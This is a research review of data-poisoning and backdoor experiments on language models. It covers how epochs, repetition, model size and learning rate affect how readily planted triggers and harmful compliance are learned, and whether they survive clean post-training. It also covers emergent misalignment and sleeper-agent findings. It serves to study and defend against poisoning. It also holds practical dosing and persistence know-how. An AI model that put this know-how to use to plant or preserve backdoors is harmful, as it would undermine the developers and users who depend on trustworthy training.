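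The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of these texts after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. The number of poisoned samples was 100 in both cases, but total exposures to them rose from 200 to 1,000. Accuracy on ordinary validation data was only 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten, so the model learned its real tasks much sooner than the backdoor. Someone who stopped training once accuracy levelled off could have concluded that 100 samples were too few. For both the 3- and the 11-billion-parameter model, the biggest changes came between the third and sixth epochs. Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate.

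An attempted defence shows the same transition. The researchers ranked all training samples by loss, expecting the poisoned ones to be hard to predict, and discarded those with the highest loss. Removing half the poisoned samples meant discarding 6.3% of the data when the model had been trained for two epochs, but 53.2% when it had been trained for six, because by then it had fitted the poisoned samples too.

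Wan and colleagues also kept all ten epochs but cut the learning rate to a tenth, and the misclassification rate fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. Multiplying exposures by the relative learning rate would count those 1,000 exposures as 100, yet they had slightly more effect than the two-epoch model's 200 exposures at the full rate. The product is therefore a rough measure of dose that underestimates the effect of training at a low learning rate. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results show the same pattern. There, 90 samples at a multiplier of 1 had a similar effect to 20 samples at a multiplier of 16, although the products are 90 and 320.

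*Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on reasoning models, also found that attack success and the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks both rose with the number of training epochs. Extra epochs repeat both the poisoned and the clean data and add gradient steps, so these experiments don't show whether 1,000 different poisoned samples in one epoch would have had the same effect as 100 samples repeated over ten epochs.

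### Ten passes over one sample or ten different samples

For ordinary pretraining, a few repeats are almost as good as new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with different amounts of repetition. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised the declining value of repeats with a formula for the effective amount of data:

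D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed. D′ never exceeds about 16 times U, however large R gets.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent number of passes' worth of new data |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
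| 100 | 16.0 |

The formula describes how well a model predicts new text after training repeatedly on its whole dataset, so there is no particular reason to expect poison to follow it. If it did, 50 samples seen ten times each would have the same effect as about 390 different samples, somewhat fewer than the 500 exposures.

In fine-tuning, repeating a small dataset can even work better than training once on a larger one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. They kept the number of updates at 51,200, with one sample per update, and varied the number of distinct samples. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on three difficult benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 samples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200. Gains levelled off after 32 to 64 passes,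 around the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training answers.

Much of this improvement came from models learning to finish their answers before the length limit. They finished only 24% of their answers after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. This habit is the same in every sample, so a model can learn it from a few samples shown many times. The planted behaviour in a simple backdoor is also the same in every poisoned sample, which suggests that repeating samples could work as well as adding new ones, or better.

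Variety has a different advantage: a model trained on several poisoned samples with the same trigger but different surrounding text learns that only the trigger matters. A model trained repeatedly on one sample can instead memorise the whole sample, and the backdoor may then fail on new prompts. To settle whether this holds for backdoors, an experiment would need to keep the number of exposures fixed while varying the number of distinct samples.

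Researchers also have to decide what counts as a different sample. In the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the 600 poisoned samples used only 208 outdated names, each paired with several wordings of the same request. Every prompt was different, but each name appeared in about three answers.

Training on more data can mean repeating some of it more often, even when the mixture of sources stays the same. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that use small runs to choose a data mixture for a large one. Suppose a source has one million tokens and should make up 1% of the data. A run of 100 million tokens uses it once, while a run of 10 billion tokens uses it 100 times. The study found that predictions from small runs fail partly because of this difference, and that they improve if the small run uses a smaller subset of each source, so that the number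 of repeats matches the large run. Repetition also increased with the amount of training data in Graf and colleagues' poisoning experiment, which fixed the poison rate but drew on only 40 texts.

How much repetition harms a model also depends on the model's size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that repeated tokens keep helping a model but also cause overfitting, and that the overfitting penalty is steeper for larger models and smaller sets of unique data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and the rest came from repeating a small subset. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform about as well as one half its size.

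Damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, and both fewer and many more did less harm. The most harmful range coincided with the point where the model was memorising the repeated text, and it shifted with model size. With about 120 repeats, models below 100 million parameters showed almost no harm, while models of around a billion parameters were damaged most. The researchers estimated from a fit that the number of repeats at which serious damage begins is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of about 0.56, so a model ten times as large reaches that point after roughly a quarter as many repeats. A pilot on a small model could therefore miss damage that the same number of repeats would cause in a larger one.

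None of the repeated text in that experiment was malicious. If a model trained on heavily repeated poisoned samples gets worse at ordinary text, the repetition itself may be responsible. The right comparison is a model trained on the same number of harmless samples, repeated equally often.

### Memorisation and forgetting in larger models

Larger models memorise more from the same exposures. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many passes over the training text each needed to predict 90% of its tokens correctly. The number fell steadily as model size increased. Larger models still memorised faster when several sizes were trained with the same learning rate, so differences in learning rate don't fully explain the effect.

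Borkar and colleagues measured how memorisation during fine-tuning grows with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on a million sequences, then gave them the first 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. The share of sequences memorised grew as a power of model size, with exponents of 0.39 for chat data, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web text. A tenfold increase in size therefore multiplied memorisation by about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8, respectively. The exponents for chat and code are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 0.63 and 0.15 to 0.72, because the study used only five model sizes and one seed for each of the two largest.

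Near-copies of a sequence in the fine-tuning data can raise the number of exposures well above the number of epochs, as sometimes happened in these runs. The memorised sequences usually shared far more short phrases with the rest of the data than did other sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn.

The clearest measurements of the opposing effects of model size and dataset size come from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They inserted questions from multiple-choice benchmarks into pretraining data and measured how much better the models did on them than on questions they had never seen. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four repeats gave a 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 5 percentage points and a 1.6-billion-parameter model an advantage of 20. The advantage shrank when they kept the model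 at 124 million parameters and increased the amount of data. With 12 repeats, it fell from 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data to indistinguishable from zero at 15 times the optimal amount.

If data and model size grow together, the two effects partly cancel out. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, for Chinchilla-optimal models.

| Parameters | 4 repeats | 12 repeats | 144 repeats |
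|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 6 | 15 | 54 |
| 350 million | 11 | 25 | 51 |
| 774 million | 16 | 32 | 47 |
| 1.6 billion | 16 | 30 | 43 |

At 144 repeats, the apparent fall in the advantage with model size is a ceiling effect. All four models answered about 96% of the repeated questions correctly, and the larger ones did better on the unseen questions.

The fixed-size result looks very different from the near-constant poison count, because more clean data removed the effect even though exposures stayed the same. One reason may be the range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues' fixed-size runs used from half to twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and Bordt and colleagues still measured a large advantage at twice that amount. Another reason may be the content, since Bordt and colleagues warn that models could forget random or unique strings differently from benchmark questions,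 and many triggers are such strings.

Forgetting depends on new data as well as on time. Bordt and colleagues repeated questions up to 144 times early in a run, and the model's advantage on them disappeared after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text. When they cycled repeatedly through the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before it was complete. Training on a small dataset for many epochs may therefore favour poison both by adding exposures and by giving the model little new text to displace what it has learned. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the contamination experiment with a newer model and also found forgetting, but the questions repeated 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after the same amount of further training. Differences between the groups of questions may explain some of the gaps in that experiment.

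Larger models seem to forget more slowly. In Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, memory of a batch shown once fell quickly and then levelled off, with larger models retaining more. Bordt and colleagues compared two OLMo models, with 1.2 and 6.9 billion parameters, after inserting benchmark questions four times. The forgetting curves matched when the larger model had trained on 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their sizes. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) still treats the relationship between model size and forgetting as an open question.

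A high learning rate helps a model learn poison quickly, but it also makes the model forget earlier training faster. AdamW usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay setting, the direct contribution of an earlier update is multiplied by about e^(−γλT) over T steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, the contribution halves in about 23,000 steps. With Borkar and colleagues' fine-tuning settings, it would shrink by less than 0.2% over 3,125 steps. A short run can therefore show almost none of the forgetting that would occur in a long one, although Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting is faster than this formula implies.

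### Controls to run

Changing the number of epochs can't match every variable at once. In Clarke and colleagues' step control, described earlier, the model trained on each poisoned sample about 210 times instead of ten. If the backdoor had appeared, the extra exposures could have been the cause.

The table returns to the 50 poisoned samples and batches of 32, and adds three runs that separate the variables.

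| Run | Exposures | Steps with poison | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 samples, ten epochs | 500 | 250 | 310 |
| B: 1,000 samples, one epoch | 50 | 25 | 31 |
| C: 100,000 samples, one epoch | 50 | 50 | 3,125 |
| D: as C, with ten copies of each poisoned sample | 500 | 460 | 3,125 |
| E: 950 clean samples repeated about 105 times, each poisoned sample once | 50 | 50 | 3,125 |

Runs B and C have the same exposures, and comparing C with D shows the effect of more exposures when the clean data stays almost the same. The best test of dataset size is to compare C with E, because they have the same exposures, poisoned steps and total steps, and differ only in whether the clean samples are new or repeated. If the backdoor is weaker in C, the greater variety of its clean data is weakening it.

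To compare repeating poisoned samples with adding distinct ones, researchers can fix the total at 500 exposures and use 500 samples once each, 250 twice, 50 ten times or 10 fifty times. The clean data, the total number of steps and the positions of the poison should stay the same. Tests on new prompts then show how many distinct samples have the same effect as one repeated sample, and running the series at two model sizes shows whether that number changes with scale.

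The learning rate has to match at the moments when the model trains on poison. A simple check is to add up

W = Σ η_t × k_t

where η_t is the learning rate at step t and k_t is the number of poisoned samples in that step's batch. Two runs with the same exposures but different values of W aren't a fair comparison. Equal values don't guarantee equal doses, because a few exposures at a high learning rate can have less effect than many at a low one. It is safer to match the exposures and the learning rate separately, and to keep the warm-up and the position of the poison the same as a share of the run.

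Researchers should test saved copies of the model throughout training and plot the attack's success rate against both exposures to the poison and total training steps. If curves from different runs line up by exposures, this suggests that the model is responding to the amount of poison it has trained on. Length of training probably matters more if they line up only by total steps. Wan and colleagues' model would have looked fairly resistant at epoch two and almost completely compromised at epoch ten. If the success rate is still rising when training stops, its final value is only a lower limit on what the same samples could achieve with more passes.

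## Testing whether larger models are more easily poisoned

To isolate the effect of model size, researchers train models of different sizes on the same poisoned data in the same way. Souly and colleagues couldn't do this in their main experiment because they trained larger models on larger corpora. Fine-tuning studies come closer to isolating size, and in many of them larger models learn the planted behaviour more readily, but the pattern depends on the behaviour and the model family.

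### Fine-tuning 24 models on the same data

Bowen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 24 models from eight series: Yi 1.5, the first two generations of Gemma, versions 1.5 and 2 of Qwen, and versions 2, 3 and 3.1 of Llama. All the models had already been through safety training. In each scenario, the researchers trained every model at the same learning rate, with 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of the examples harmful.

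The researchers simulated three scenarios. In malicious fine-tuning, a customer hides answers to harmful requests among harmless book passages to remove a model's safety training. In imperfect curation, a company unintentionally uses training data that leans to one political side, which the researchers imitated with hostile answers about Joe Biden. In data contamination, an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year.

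After each epoch the researchers scored the models' answers and subtracted the score from before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression that amounts to

learned score = α_s + δ_p + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters, α_s is a separate starting level for each series and δ_p an adjustment for each poison rate. Because every series has its own starting level, the slope β depends only on comparisons between sizes within a series. The table gives β, with standard errors in brackets.

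| Scenario | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs | p-value after 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious fine-tuning | 0.037 (0.017) | 0.056 (0.019) | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 |
| Imperfect curation | 0.021 (0.025) | 0.035 (0.020) | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 |
| Data contamination (backdoor) | 0.017 (0.013) | 0.028 (0.015) | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 |

All the slopes are positive, but the evidence is weakest for the backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger. The slopes aren't comparable because the first scenario's score runs from 0 to 1 and the other two scores run from −1 to 1.

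The backdoor score also has a flaw that could hide a trend with model size. It multiplies a term for whether the code is insecure (+0.5 or −0.5) by a quality rating (1 to 5) minus 3. As printed, the formula gives terrible but secure code (−0.5 × −2 = 1) the same top score as excellent insecure code (0.5 × 2 = 1). Small models probably write more terrible code, which would inflate their scores. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning removes only part of this error.

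Bowen and colleagues found no consistent sign that the size trend weakens at lower poison rates, but the lowest rate they tested above zero was 0.5%, or 25 harmful examples. They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models, but these can't extend the trend because OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes and its moderation system blocked every poisoned version of two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in the malicious scenario.

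### How steep the slope is

The slope for malicious fine-tuning after five epochs, 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020, can serve as a worked example. An approximate 95% interval is 0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.020, or 0.024 to 0.102. If the regression used natural logarithms, as is usual, the predicted difference between two sizes is

β × ln(N₂/N₁)

| Comparison | ln(N₂/N₁) | Predicted rise in score | 95% interval |
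|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Any tenfold increase | 2.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.40 |

The harm score rises by about a quarter of its scale from the smallest model to the largest, but the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from a tenth to two fifths.

The interval may also be too narrow. Results from one model at several poison rates aren't independent, so the researchers grouped related results when they calculated the standard errors. They say in the text that they grouped by model, which gives 24 groups, but in the table caption they say they grouped by series, which gives eight. With eight groups, a common correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.36, which widens the interval to between 0.016 and 0.110. The p-value for imperfect curation would then rise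 from 0.022 to about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

### Poisoned preference data

Preference learning trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned this stage in 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the same learning rate and adapter settings for all. Both attacks used a trigger. Content injection made a model mention a chosen brand or political topic, while alignment deterioration made its answers less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions.

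The table shows the six model series with published results for more than one size. Each figure is an average over four targets. For content injection, it is the percentage-point increase in the share of answers that mention the target. For alignment deterioration, it is the number of points lost on a quality score. Both measures compare the triggered model with an unpoisoned model that had the same training.

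| Series | Parameters (billions) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size doesn't inherently protect a model from poisoning and that its effect is mixed. This fits content injection, where success rises with size in three model series and falls in the other three, but not alignment deterioration, which gets worse with size in all six.

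Most of these series have only two model sizes, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly, so its error can't be estimated. Qwen 2.5 has six sizes, and a line fitted to its averages for alignment deterioration rises by 8.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 12.0. For content injection the slope is more than three times as steep, at 32 points, but the results are so scattered that the interval runs from −1 to 64. With only three sizes, the standard error would be multiplied by 12.7 instead of 2.8 to get the interval, and almost no slope would be distinguishable from zero.

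The choice of trigger can change which model looks more vulnerable. When Fu and colleagues tested eight triggers on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 14B, the attack worked better on the larger model for six triggers and on the smaller model for two. The difference ranged from 59 percentage points in one direction to 19 in the other.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an earlier study, found no effect of model size on poisoning in human-feedback training. In this method, a reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger meant to make the chat model comply with harmful requests. When 0.5% of the preference data was poisoned, the reward models' accuracy at picking the safer answer to triggered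 prompts fell from 73% to 43% in the smaller model and from 76% to 45% in the larger. Chat models of both sizes acquired the backdoor when about 5% of the data was poisoned.

Comparing two models so close in size can't rule out a trend like the one Bowen and colleagues found, which would predict a difference of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rando and Tramèr also trained both chat models with 7-billion-parameter reward models to save compute, so only the chat models differed in size.

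### Behaviours that don't follow the trend

Even within one model series, whether larger models are more easily poisoned can depend on what the poisoned data trains them to do. Wan and colleagues tested a false-label attack, in which a chosen phrase makes the model classify negative texts as positive, on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. With 100 falsely labelled samples, the smallest model misclassified about 40% of the test texts and the two larger models misclassified nearly all of them. Both larger models were close to the 100% ceiling, which may hide a difference between them. When the poisoned samples had correct labels, the misclassification rate was 24.8% for the smallest model and 55.6% in the comparable result for a larger model.

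In their second attack, the phrase made a model give useless answers to any kind of task. This time the largest model was the most resistant, with performance falling by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. The gap may be partly noise, since repeated runs of one configuration produced drops of between 8.0 and 43.5 points.

*PoisonForge* (2026), a newer benchmark, found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success. It tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with ten poisoned examples that made up 1% of its fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average.

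### Emergent misalignment from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Experiments on emergent misalignment cover a much wider range of model sizes. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and fine-tuned a copy of each on secure code as a control. They then compared the two versions' responses to 240 unrelated prompts, scored from 0 to 10 for alignment. They trained the open models with two seeds.

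Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their controls on both seeds. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. With only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation is roughly 0.19 to 0.89. The correlation also relies on a third-party estimate of GPT-4o's size, 200 billion parameters.

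The trend depends heavily on the four largest models. Among the nine with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between the published scores and the logarithm of size is only about 0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Dickson and colleagues' 2025 study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though that trend wasn't significant either.

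Models below 200 billion parameters can also be poisoned. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Clarke and colleagues' risky financial advice had a clear effect on an 8-billion-parameter model. A weak result in a small model can also come from the data mixture. The bird-name backdoor, for example, became strong only after the researchers added clean data.

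### Size in pretraining

The pretraining evidence covers a narrower range of model sizes. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes indirect poisoning, which teaches a model secret responses that never appear in its training data. Among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the effect was easiest to detect in the largest, where the p-value was as low as 10⁻⁵⁵. However, a p-value measures how incompatible a result is with chance, not how strongly the poison changed the model.

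The size of the model used to make the poison also affects the result. For the same 135-million-parameter victim, the p-value fell from about 8 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when the researchers made the poison with a 1.4-billion-parameter model instead of a 135-million-parameter one. If an experimenter makes each model's poison with another model of the same size, larger models appear more susceptible partly because their poison is better.

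For general damage to a model, Halder and colleagues found that both C and a in their power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, rise with model size. A larger C means more damage at high poison rates, but a larger a means that the damage falls faster as the rate drops. As an illustration, if a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one has C = 3 and a = 1, the large model is damaged more above a poison rate of about 0.4% and less below it. A size trend measured at 5% poison might therefore reverse at 0.01%.

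### Four possible explanations

Larger models may be more easily poisoned because they need fewer examples to learn. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, they needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate. If faster learning is the only difference, smaller models should eventually catch up. In the malicious scenario, however, Bowen and colleagues' slope grew from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.062 after two, then stayed at about that level. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the learning rate was falling towards zero, so the smaller models had little chance to catch up.

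Some smaller models may also have shown no emergent misalignment only because training ended too soon. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for only about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, was last aligned at step 8. In the one run of each that became misaligned, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was last aligned at step 28 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at step 32. Training the smaller models for several times as many steps would test this explanation. For very simple behaviours, model size may make no difference, since Tan and colleagues' threshold was similar for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

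Another possibility is that larger models start with different safety training and have more safety to lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were initially better aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, even after controlling for size. But starting alignment didn't predict the gap between the insecure-code model and its secure-code control (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Starting alignment therefore seems to predict how much safety a model loses in any fine-tuning, rather than how much it loses because of bad data.

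Post-training may still matter. The average gap was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 for its base model, which has the same number of parameters.

Bowen and colleagues' slope may include a general loss of safety from fine-tuning, because they subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning rather than its score after fine-tuning on clean data. Their runs at a 0% poison rate would allow them to subtract the latter. Safety training can't fully explain the size trend, however, because Wan and colleagues also found one for misclassified texts, where there are no refusals to remove.

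The training recipe is a third candidate. Bowen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues each used one learning rate for every size. Developers often use lower rates for larger models, so a shared rate may be relatively high for the large ones and exaggerate their susceptibility. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. That reduction is larger than the whole gap in ten of their 12 open models. They also set a separate learning rate for each open model, which avoids a poorly matched shared rate, but the rate then varies with size. Trying several learning rates at each size would separate the effect of the rate from that of size.

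All three studies used LoRA adapters. At a fixed rank, these are proportionally smaller in wider models, although Bowen and colleagues argue that they keep the relative number of trainable parameters about the same at every model size. For a square weight matrix of width d, an adapter of rank r has 2rd trainable parameters, compared with d² in the matrix, so its relative size is 2r/d. At rank 16, this is 1.6% for a width of 2,048 and 0.4% for a width of 8,192. The larger models learned more harmful behaviour with proportionally smaller adapters, so proportionally larger adapters can't explain the upward trend. Whether full fine-tuning would give the same slope is unknown.

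Finally, a larger model may be better at carrying out what it has learned. Bowen and colleagues' harm score is higher for specific and convincing answers, which favours capable models. Fu and colleagues' results are mixed when the model only has to mention a brand, which takes little skill. Ability therefore probably accounts for part of the slope in the malicious scenario. It is less likely to explain the trend in Wan and colleagues' first attack, where the models only had to choose a label. Reporting refusals separately from answer quality would help test this explanation. If refusals fell equally at every size and only answer quality rose with size, the trend would reflect ability.

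Alignment deterioration has the opposite problem, because larger models usually give better answers before poisoning, so their scores can fall further. Reporting the drop as a share of the unpoisoned model's score would show whether the trend still holds.

### Why one family's trend may not hold for another

In Bowen and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 went against the trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Its estimated slopes were −0.063 for malicious fine-tuning and −0.141 for imperfect curation. The researchers had singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, which made its extreme estimates more likely to be partly due to chance, so they used a method that pulls each family's slope towards the average. Even with this adjustment, the probability of a negative slope was 96% for malicious fine-tuning and over 99.9% for imperfect curation, but it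 was only 64% for the backdoor.

One suggested explanation for the reversal in Gemma 2 is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another. The smallest Gemma 2 model was also more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the reversal may be due to its weakness rather than the larger models' resistance. The reversal doesn't extend to every attack, since alignment deterioration was worse in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

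Without Gemma 2, the slope is statistically significant in all three scenarios after every epoch, except after the first epoch in the backdoor scenario. But leaving out a family because it doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more reliable than it is. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average slope, and a ninth family could differ from that average as much as Gemma 2 does.

Model families also differ greatly at similar sizes. In Fu and colleagues' content-injection test, average success was 67 points for Llama 2 7B, 43 for Llama 3 8B and 18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 1.5 14B, which scored 82 points, would suggest that success rises steeply with size, while comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B would suggest a steep fall. Bowen and colleagues gave each family its own starting level, which avoids mistaking differences between families for an effect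 of size but still assumes the same slope for every family.

### How far the trend is established

The evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning is strongest for harmful compliance after fine-tuning and for alignment deterioration after preference learning. In both cases, larger models usually do worse than smaller ones of the same family, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models' abilities and how much from the training recipe. Emergent misalignment probably also increases with model size, but the evidence for this depends on a few very large models and two kinds of training data.

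Susceptibility to backdoors in general has not been shown to grow with model size. Bowen and colleagues' backdoor result is inconclusive, content injection results vary by model family, and the sizes Rando and Tramèr compared were too close together to show a trend. In pretraining, Hu and colleagues' results at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters overlapped. There is also no good evidence that larger models are reliably safer. The largest model in any of these backdoor comparisons had 72 billion parameters, and the 671-billion-parameter result concerns misbehaviour without a trigger.

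## Testing whether the effect survives later clean training

A backdoor that works at the end of one training stage may have disappeared by the end of the next. Someone who poisons pretraining data needs the backdoor to survive post-training, because developers put a base model through it before the public uses the model. Many small experiments test only whether the backdoor was installed. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested their 72 gibberish models as base models and didn't post-train them. Most of the fine-tuning studies described so far tested each model as soon as its poisoned run ended.

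Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour remains after further training on clean data. The simplest measure is a ratio:

persistence = success rate after clean training / success rate before it

By this measure, a backdoor whose success rate falls from 100% to 20% after clean training has a persistence of 20%. The ratio is hard to interpret when the rate before clean training is already 100%, because two models with that rate may have learned the backdoor to very different degrees. The ratio is meaningless when the test before clean training can't detect a behaviour that the model has already learned, which can happen with base models.

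### Fading under ordinary clean data

Souly and colleagues waited until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data to measure how the backdoor faded. They did this for at least 1,700 steps with three backdoors, each planted with a different mixture of poisoned and clean batches. All three weakened slowly but at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depends on when they are tested. With only three backdoors to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last longest.

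In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches into Pythia's pretraining after 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, then finished the schedule on clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if success on such a curve is 90% after 10 clean steps and 75% after 100, it is still about 64% after 550, where a straight line through the first two points would reach zero. The learning rate was close to its minimum in this part of pretraining, which probably slowed the decline.

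Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, and nearly all near-miss triggers soon stopped making the model switch to German. Testing near-miss triggers straight after the poisoning would therefore make the backdoor look easier to notice than it is in the finished model.

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor almost completely. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean samples, however many poisoned samples the model had trained on. But the same amount of clean data hardly weakened the backdoor when the poison was shuffled through it. Shuffled poison keeps reinforcing the backdoor until training ends, so the near-constant number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor doesn't predict how long it lasts once the poison stops.

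### Clean data that contradicts the behaviour

Weakening a backdoor takes far less data if the data directly opposes the poisoned behaviour. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. The attack's success rate dropped sharply after 50 to 100 of these samples and was below 30% after 100, although it didn't reach zero. With Pythia, 2,000 such samples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

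The researchers suggest that the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor may have been easy to remove because OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of additional weights. Real safety data is also less targeted, since it covers many behaviours and developers are unlikely to include examples that counter a backdoor they don't know about.

Including the trigger in the corrective data makes removal easier still. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One epoch on 1,000 samples, 200 of them with a trigger, made the models repeat a hostile phrase in at least 95% of triggered tests. Another epoch, on 1,000 samples that apparently paired the same trigger with normal answers, cut this to 1% or less at every size. Only a developer who already knew the trigger could build such a dataset, so the experiment can't show whether small models lose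 backdoors in ordinary post-training.

### Which behaviours survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for models of five sizes, then turned the models into chatbots with two stages of clean post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Three of the four planted behaviours survived both stages.

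| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO | Pattern across model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of prompts | None clear |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | More text leaked than a hand-written attack extracts from unpoisoned models, except at the smallest size | Stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers | None clear |
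| Favouring a product or a false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the planted answer | None clear |

The researchers called a behaviour persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with unpoisoned models. That definition doesn't measure how much of the effect post-training removed. Their poisoned documents imitated conversations, and they couldn't measure most of the behaviours in base models, which don't yet hold conversations. The harmful-request backdoor could therefore have failed because safety training erased it or because the models never learned it properly.

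### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

The idea that larger models retain backdoors more firmly comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor, which persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, so the experiment only approximates an attack on web text.

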